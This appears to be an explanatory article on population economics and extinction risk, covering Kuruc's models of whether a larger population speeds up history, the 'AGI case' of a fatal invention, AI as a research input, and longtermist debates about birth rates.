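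The more general test in the June version is whether something happens once per year or once per life. Kuruc applies it to natural resources. A forest regrows by a certain amount each year, however many people there are, so a larger population gets less of it per life. If λ is 1 and people lose no knowledge, the gain from ideas disappears from Eden and Kuruc's formula, leaving only the loss from sharing resources. Nothing would then offset the 3.5 percent gain from extra resources in the earlier example of four billion people instead of eight.

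Having more people alive at once can still make lives better, because they share fixed costs that recur. The one-off cost of inventing a product is no smaller per life if people arrive sooner, because humanity pays it once either way. But someone has to be trained in a rare speciality each time a practitioner retires, perhaps every 50 years, and if more people live during those years, each bears less of the cost. Geruso and Spears's argument about shared costs therefore still holds for recurring costs, such as maintaining a sea wall.

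Some research also takes a fixed amount of time. If a drug trial has to follow patients for ten years, doubling the population does not shorten it, and twice as many people live through the wait. Kuruc concedes in a footnote that time would then belong in the equation, and in this example it would count against the larger population.

In *debate depopulation matters*, a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reviewer of Spears and Geruso's *After the Spike* explained that they expect depopulation to make average quality of life significantly worse, as well as reducing the total. The ideas argument supports them if the average is taken over people alive in a given year. They need something more, such as recurring costs or knowledge loss, to extend the claim to the average over everyone who ever lives. One commenter, almost certainly Kuruc, had helped with the book's research and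 was working with Fryxell. He agreed with the book's main claims but put his agreement that depopulation is bad at only 60 percent.

### Is it better if the same lives happen sooner?

Even if faster progress improves no one's life, someone might prefer a history that takes 500,000 years to an identical one that takes a million. Economists call this pure time preference. With any positive rate of time preference, a larger population is better simply because good lives and discoveries come earlier. Kuruc does not take a side on whether governments should discount the future this way. People are impatient about their own lives, but it is harder to see why someone's wellbeing should count for less because they were born later.

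Economists also discount the future because humanity may not survive to see it, a reason that does not depend on impatience. If humanity ends on a fixed date, a larger population lives more person-years before then, and the additional person-years have the best technology.

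## How do extinction risk and AI change the case for more people?

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in year 500. In the example with two levels of technology, reaching the high level takes 100,000 person-years. A population of 100 lives only 50,000 person-years before the asteroid hits, so it never reaches that level. A population of 500 lives 250,000, the last 150,000 of them at the high level. If a year of life is worth 5 at the low level and 10 at the high level, the larger population averages 8 per year instead of 5, and its total is eight times as large.

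The first 50,000 person-years are the same in both histories, so nobody in them gains. The average rises only because the larger population fits in more lives before the asteroid hits, and the last lives are the best. In his 2024 draft, Kuruc shows that a population 10 percent larger in every year has the same effect as postponing the asteroid until 10 percent more person-years have passed. A government that could postpone an asteroid would do so mainly because more people would get to live, and the effect on average income would seem trivial. Kuruc thinks economists should look at a larger population the same way and ask first whether it means more people will ever live.

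### The AGI case

The asteroid's date doesn't depend on human activity, so this extinction is exogenous. Extinction is endogenous if it comes from something people do or invent. In his 2023 slides, Kuruc calls one version "the AGI case", after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. In this case, the high level of technology includes something that kills everyone soon after people reach it. The 100 people get there after 1,000 years and the 500 people after 200, so both populations have lived 100,000 person-years by then.

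In another version, the high level lets a single person build a weapon that kills everyone, and each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being evil enough to do it. On average, such a person comes along after another 100,000 person-years, whatever the population size.

The 2024 draft gives "Advanced A.I." as an example of a technology that ends humanity, but Kuruc doesn't argue that AI will be fatal, and he gives no probability of his own. The model would be the same for any other such technology. In the model, a certain level of technology is deadly whenever people reach it, which leaves out the possibility of preparing for it. If governments need decades to agree on safety rules regardless of population size, a smaller population would have more time to agree on them before the dangerous technology arrived.

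The AGI case also changes what we should think about depopulation, although Kuruc does not work this out. The shrinking population in Jones's Empty Planet has 800 billion person-years left, enough to make it about 1.6 times as productive as today. If the fatal technology arrives when productivity is 1.5 times today's, a stable population of eight billion reaches that level in about 79 years and the shrinking one in about 157, but both live 633 billion more person-years first. If it arrives only when productivity has doubled, the stable population lives 1.87 trillion more person-years before then, while the shrinking one dies out after 800 billion without reaching it. So on these assumptions, depopulation reduces the total person-years lived only if the fatal technology is fairly far away.

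### Why duplicated research would save lives

Duplicated research (λ below 1) weakens the case for a larger population when the question is living standards, but strengthens it in the AGI case. With λ at 0.75, the 500 people live about 150,000 person-years before reaching the fatal technology, 50,000 more than the 100 people do. With λ at 1.25, collaboration means they reach it after only 67,000 person-years, a third fewer than with 100 people. Both results hold even if every invention before the fatal one makes life better.

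The average living standard does not change in either case, because both populations go through the same levels of technology in the same proportions and stop at the same point.

Knowledge loss usually works like a λ above 1, since a smaller population forgets more on the way and so takes more person-years to reach the fatal technology. It may never reach it, because productivity in Eden and Kuruc's model settles at a level that depends on population size, and for a small population that level could be below the dangerous one. The small population would then be poorer than a larger one but safe from that particular invention.

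The 2024 draft compares a larger population with a smaller one under six possible causes of extinction:

| What ends humanity | Person-years ever lived in the larger population | Average living standard in the larger population |
|---|---|---|
| An event unrelated to people, such as an asteroid | More | The same or higher |
| A fatal invention, such as advanced AI | More if λ is below 1, the same at 1, fewer above 1 | The same |
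| A risk that comes with every person-year, such as a rogue actor | The same | Lower if λ is below 1, the same at 1, higher above 1 |
| A risk that technology reduces | More | Higher |
| Crowding, such as ecological collapse | Depends on how fast the risk rises | Depends on how fast the risk rises |
| Fertility that stays below replacement | More | Higher |

Crowding could raise the risk of extinction. The expected number of future person-years is the population divided by the yearly risk of extinction. If doubling the population raises that risk by half, expected person-years rise by a third. If it triples the risk, they fall by a third. So someone who argues against a larger population because humanity is close to an ecological limit has to show that the risk would rise faster than the population. Kuruc says that little is known about whether it would.

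### What is an additional person worth?

The slides give a formula for the value of adding one person on the total view:

value of an additional person = p × u

Here p is the probability that humanity's eventual extinction will be exogenous, and u is the wellbeing of the last person who ever lives. The added person's own wellbeing is missing because adding someone today moves everyone after them one place later in the order of human lives. If an exogenous event such as an asteroid strike ends history on a fixed date, one more person lives before then, and the extra place is the last one in the order. If a fatal invention ends history after a fixed number of lives, humanity gains nothing.

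If the last person has a wellbeing of 10 and the chance of exogenous extinction is 30 percent, an additional person is worth 3, which is 30 percent of 10. That could be less than the added person's own wellbeing, or more if they live in a very poor period. This calculation assumes that λ is 1 and that people lose no knowledge.

To estimate p, Kuruc cites a 2023 forecasting tournament by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Forecasters with strong track records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent, and experts on particular risks put it at 6 percent. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes at 0.004 percent. On those figures, natural causes account for less than half a percent of the risk this century, and an additional person would be worth almost nothing.

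But these forecasts are a poor guide to p, which is about how humanity eventually ends. They show which risks matter most this century, and they give humanity at least a 94 percent chance of surviving past 2100. People may get through the dangerous inventions and survive until a natural event kills everyone much later, in which case p could be large.

The two kinds of extinction risk are also hard to separate. Even the risk of an asteroid strike is partly endogenous, because a richer civilization might deflect the asteroid. Kuruc wrote "I remain confused about all of this!" on a slide about such cases.

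In his draft, Kuruc nevertheless thinks the most likely single case is a fatal invention or a rogue actor with λ close to 1, so that a larger population "truly does nothing but accelerate history". He also concludes that larger populations probably increase the expected number of people who will ever live, and with it total and average wellbeing. These conclusions are compatible because population can still matter in the less likely cases. For example, if there is a 90 percent chance that population makes no difference and a 10 percent chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity on a fixed date, doubling the population raises the expected number of person-years by 10 percent (assuming both histories would otherwise be equally long).

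The second conclusion is weaker than this example suggests, because in some of his cases a larger population means fewer lives. To show that a larger population is better in expectation, he would need probabilities for those cases as well, and he doesn't give any.

In the 2025 forum debate, Kuruc moved only from 50 to 60 percent agreement that depopulation is bad, mainly because more people could bring a fatal invention sooner. These percentages are positions on the forum's scale, not probabilities. He imagined that it takes 200 billion lives' worth of progress to reach a technology that soon kills everyone, so adding people today only brings extinction forward. About 120 billion people have been born so far. At today's rate of roughly 140 million births a year, the other 80 billion would take about 570 years, and at half that rate twice as long. He called this a toy example, but thought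 there was too little evidence to be confident that more people help in the real world.

### AI and the growth rate

Kuruc has said less about AI as a source of economic growth. The survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists, employees of AI companies and others what would happen if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025, and about ten million fewer jobs.

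In a forum comment, probably about this survey and therefore from about spring 2026, Kuruc called 3.5 percent "under-ratedly big". He guessed that without AI, growth might fall to about 1.75 percent by 2050 as populations age and ideas get harder to find, so AI would double it. His guess is close to the 1.7 percent that the survey gives as the typical long-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters. He also disagreed with a suggestion that the economists had not thought much about AI, since the survey seemed to have picked people who work on it.

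If AI doubled economic growth from 1.75 to 3.5 percent a year, as Kuruc describes, the economy would double in 20 years instead of 40. The additional growth would raise output by 3 percent in less than two years. In the climate model that Kuruc helped build, stabilizing the population instead of letting it shrink raises productivity by about the same amount by 2100. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the effect of AI is so much larger that this doesn't change the comparison.

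Kuruc has not predicted when AGI will arrive. In a comment apparently from early 2024 or before, he said he had "very weak priors over AGI timelines" and was too confused to form his own view. He was praising a post that estimated the date from outside evidence, which he found more reliable than what he had relied on before.

### What if AI does the research?

Kuruc does not seem to have said publicly what would happen to his argument if AI replaced human researchers, so the rest of this part is inference from his equations.

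If AI only makes human researchers more productive, α rises in the growth equation, but Kuruc's result still holds. AI is itself a product of earlier ideas, so reaching it takes the same number of person-years at any population size. If AI doubles what each researcher achieves, doubling productivity takes about 0.93 trillion person-years instead of 1.87 trillion, whether four billion or eight billion people are alive. In the AGI case, though, doubling what each researcher achieves also halves the number of lives lived before the fatal invention.

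If AI works in place of people, the link between population and ideas weakens. If AI systems did nine times as much research as humans, and the number of systems did not depend on the number of people, 1 percent more people would add only 0.1 percent to research effort. As the human share of research shrinks, the model approaches Kuruc's case with λ at zero, where technology advances at the same speed regardless of population.

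In that case, populations of 100 and 500 both reach the high level of technology in year 1,000. If the technology is fatal, the larger population has lived 500,000 person-years by then, compared with 100,000 for the smaller one. More births no longer make the danger arrive sooner, so Kuruc's main doubt about the case against depopulation disappears.

The ideas argument also fails, because additional people no longer speed up progress, and 400,000 more person-years pass at the low level of technology. If the total number of people who will ever live were fixed, it would be better for most of them to be born late. More people would still be good on the total view if their lives were good, but they would not make anyone else richer through new ideas. The economic side of Jones's Empty Planet would also no longer hold, since AI could keep raising living standards while the population shrank.

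This depends on whether the number of AI systems is independent of the number of people. If a larger population builds proportionally more data centres, each additional person also adds some AI researchers, and λ could stay close to 1. That seems plausible while people still do most of the work of building and paying for data centres, but less so as AI takes over that work.

How much this matters depends on AI's share of research. If AI did a quarter of research and its contribution did not depend on population, 1 percent more people would still add about 0.75 percent to research effort. But a child born now will not start a research career until about 2050, so the relevant share is AI's share from then on. If AI is doing nearly all research by then, additional researchers will add very little.

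### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

Progress brings the danger from AGI closer, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2024 working paper, that faster progress can lower the total risk of extinction. One reason is that humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. Another is that richer people are willing to spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. The yearly risk may rise at first and then fall as safety spending catches up, and faster growth makes the safer period start sooner.

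Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year until productivity has doubled. Eight billion people would take 233 years to double it and face a total risk of about 21 percent, much lower than the roughly 37 percent that four billion would face over the 467 years they need.

In his slides, Kuruc gets a different result because he assumes that the yearly risk is proportional to the number of people. A dangerous technology needs someone willing to misuse it, and a population twice as large has twice as many people who would. The population of four billion then faces a risk of 0.05 percent a year, or the same 21 percent over 467 years. On this assumption, a larger population is no more likely than a smaller one to reach safety through growth.

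Kuruc's assumption fits a bioweapon that anyone could build. It fits nuclear war less well, because that risk depends on a few governments, and a world of four billion might have just as many nuclear powers. The risk from advanced AI may also depend more on how many companies build it and how they behave than on how many people are alive. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's first reason works only if the risk comes from spending time at a dangerous stage. If the risk comes from inventing something, as in the AGI case, inventing it sooner doesn't reduce the risk.

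The philosopher Toby Ord considers a similar question in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that moves everything, from science to moral norms, forward by a year, and argues that whether this is good depends on whether humanity also ends a year earlier. Kuruc describes his own result as a special case of Ord's.

### Should longtermists worry about birth rates?

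Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. Many longtermists hope for a future with an enormous number of good lives. In an essay collection on longtermism, Geruso and Spears (2023) point out that this future could be lost even without a plague or war, if people keep having small families. If the whole world had today's US birth rate, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. By 2350 there would be about 20 million births a year, fewer than at any time since the ninth century.

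Even if low fertility were temporary, a few centuries of it could leave a population so small that a disaster it would once have survived could wipe it out. The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill has a related worry, that a stagnating world could remain at a dangerous level of technology for a long time.

*Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, by Alexandrie and Eden, gives some theoretical support for taking population seriously. They find that in standard population models, some other interventions can do at least as much lasting good per dollar as reducing extinction risk. This is easy to see on the total view. If the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives times the number of people who will live if it does, raising either by 1 percent is worth the same. But the larger population has to last, because a baby boom that fades after a century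 adds very little to a future of millions of years.

Critics doubt that depopulation would last. *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper depopulation*, a forum post, objects that below-replacement fertility is recent and that the forecasts extend it for many times longer than it has existed. Housing and land would also be cheaper in a shrinking world, which might lead people to have larger families. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility has never returned to replacement in any of the 26 countries where lifetime births per woman have fallen below 1.9. That is good evidence that a recovery will not come soon, but it covers only a few decades, so it is weak evidence about the year 2300.

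Other longtermists accept that more people would be good but would not make it a priority. Some think there is a better than even chance that people will create conscious digital minds within a thousand years. If so, the number of minds in the far future would depend on computers and the decisions of whoever runs them, and today's birth rates would hardly affect it. They also point out that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American incomes over the past 60 years. The rising share of people doing research accounts for more than twice as much, and only about 1 percent of Americans do research now. If the worry is that a small population might not survive a disaster, refuges and emergency food supplies would probably help more cheaply than millions of additional births.

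Longer lives would also increase the number of people alive at once, and Kuruc and the philosopher David Manley have written a chapter on delaying aging. In the speed-of-history model, a healthy year added to an existing life counts the same as a year lived by someone new. The added year could also contribute to research much sooner, because the person already has an education.

The critics' case for giving birth rates lower priority is strongest if AI takes over research within the next few decades. Depopulation would take centuries to make humanity small enough to be vulnerable, so governments would have time to respond. They may have much less time to deal with a dangerous AI system, and nobody born this year will be old enough to help.
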